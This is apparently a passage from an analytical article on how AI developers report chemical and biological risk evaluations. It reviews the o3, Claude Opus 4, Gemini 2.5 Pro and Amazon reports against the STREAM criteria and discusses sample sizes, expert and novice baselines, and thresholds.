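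Such a rule makes it harder to move the threshold after seeing the results, but it still depends on reliable measurements. Suppose a model raises novices' true success rate from 30% to 70%, a gain of 40 points against a threshold of 30. With ten people in each group, the observed gain would fall below the threshold nearly a quarter of the time. The developer should therefore set the sample size along with the threshold, and state what will happen if the interval includes both safe and dangerous values.

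### What three developers left out

Two months after publishing the STREAM standard, some of its creators used it to assess spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examines these reports because they were among the most detailed available. All three predate STREAM, so the developers could not have written them to satisfy it.

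The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to OpenAI's test of laboratory protocols. The best-documented test in the Claude report met 11 of 23, and the best-documented one in the Gemini report met 5 of 19. Together, the three reports at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria in the overall comparison. Much of the missing information was therefore of a kind that another company had already published.

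The Gemini report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models and gave no expert scores. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, the model scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests, and chance could explain the difference on the other three. Readers of the original report could see that the model had improved, but not that it had reached expert level.

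Their corrected comparison also has a flaw, which they disclose. On the virology test, Gemini had to choose one correct answer, while the experts had to identify every correct statement. The experts had the harder task, so their lower score can't be compared directly with the model's.

The o3 report shows that an easier answer format can hide a difference between models. When the models had to choose one answer on the virology test, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. When SecureBio later required them to identify every correct statement, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The two versions also used slightly different sets of questions, so the format may not explain the whole 9-point gap.

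None of the three reports gave an example question from its tests, a full account of how the developer tried to get the best performance from the model, or the results that would have changed its conclusion about risk. Reed and colleagues note that Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests, while OpenAI used indicative thresholds internally. But neither company's report explained what combination of results would have led to a higher risk level.

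Deciding whether a report meets a criterion takes some judgement. For most tests, two of the researchers assessed the report separately and then settled their disagreements with the third researcher, but only one first assessed the Gemini report. The researchers also sent their findings to the companies for comment. The findings cover three reports from one spring, and Reed and colleagues have the impression that reporting has become more detailed over time.

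### Comparison groups in release decisions

Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a controlled trial of how much the model helped people plan and acquire biological weapons. In a summary of earlier studies, Gupta and colleagues list 8 to 10 people per condition and performance ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. They describe the analysis as descriptive, which means it did not test whether the differences could be due to chance.

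With groups that small, the ratios are uncertain. If the scores in each group had a standard deviation equal to half the group's average, the 95% interval would be about 1.6 to 4.0 for Opus and 1.1 to 2.7 for Sonnet. The trial would then be fairly good evidence that Opus helped, but weak evidence that it helped more than Sonnet did.

The comparisons that developers and their testers report vary widely.

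| Evaluation | Comparison reported | Absent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, planning trial, 2025 | People without the model | Significance test |
| Claude Opus 4 and o3, virology test, 2025 | Human baseline score | Confidence intervals for the models' scores |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, biology and chemistry tests, 2025 | Earlier Gemini models | Expert scores |
| GPT-5.5, SecureBio's virology test, 2026 | Experts | Novices |
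| Amazon's pre-release model, attack plans, 2026 | Novices with a search engine | Plans by the model alone, and revisions without the model |

An expert reference can support a decision to strengthen safeguards without a novice trial. If a model outscores specialists on practical questions, a developer may reasonably assume that it could help some novices and act before measuring the uplift. The same reference is less useful for deciding to relax safeguards, because a model that scores below experts may still know far more than a novice can find online. For that decision, the developer needs an internet-only group large enough to rule out a gain that would matter.

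Amazon's practice changed between 2025 and 2026. According to Gupta and colleagues, its evaluation of the earlier Nova Premier model relied on three specialists who scored answers to 120 prompts. The later study included novices with only a search engine, so Amazon could distinguish good advice from advice that improved people's plans. Amazon used the radiological result to decide where to intervene. Before release, it trained the model on examples aimed at that weakness and updated the filters that block dangerous content.

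Amazon then repeated the test and found that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. The paper gives neither the scores nor the number of participants for the second round. Under a rule that requires statistical significance, a model can pass a retest either because the safeguards work or because fewer people took part. If the second round had half as many volunteers as the first, the smallest statistically significant gain would be about 40% larger.
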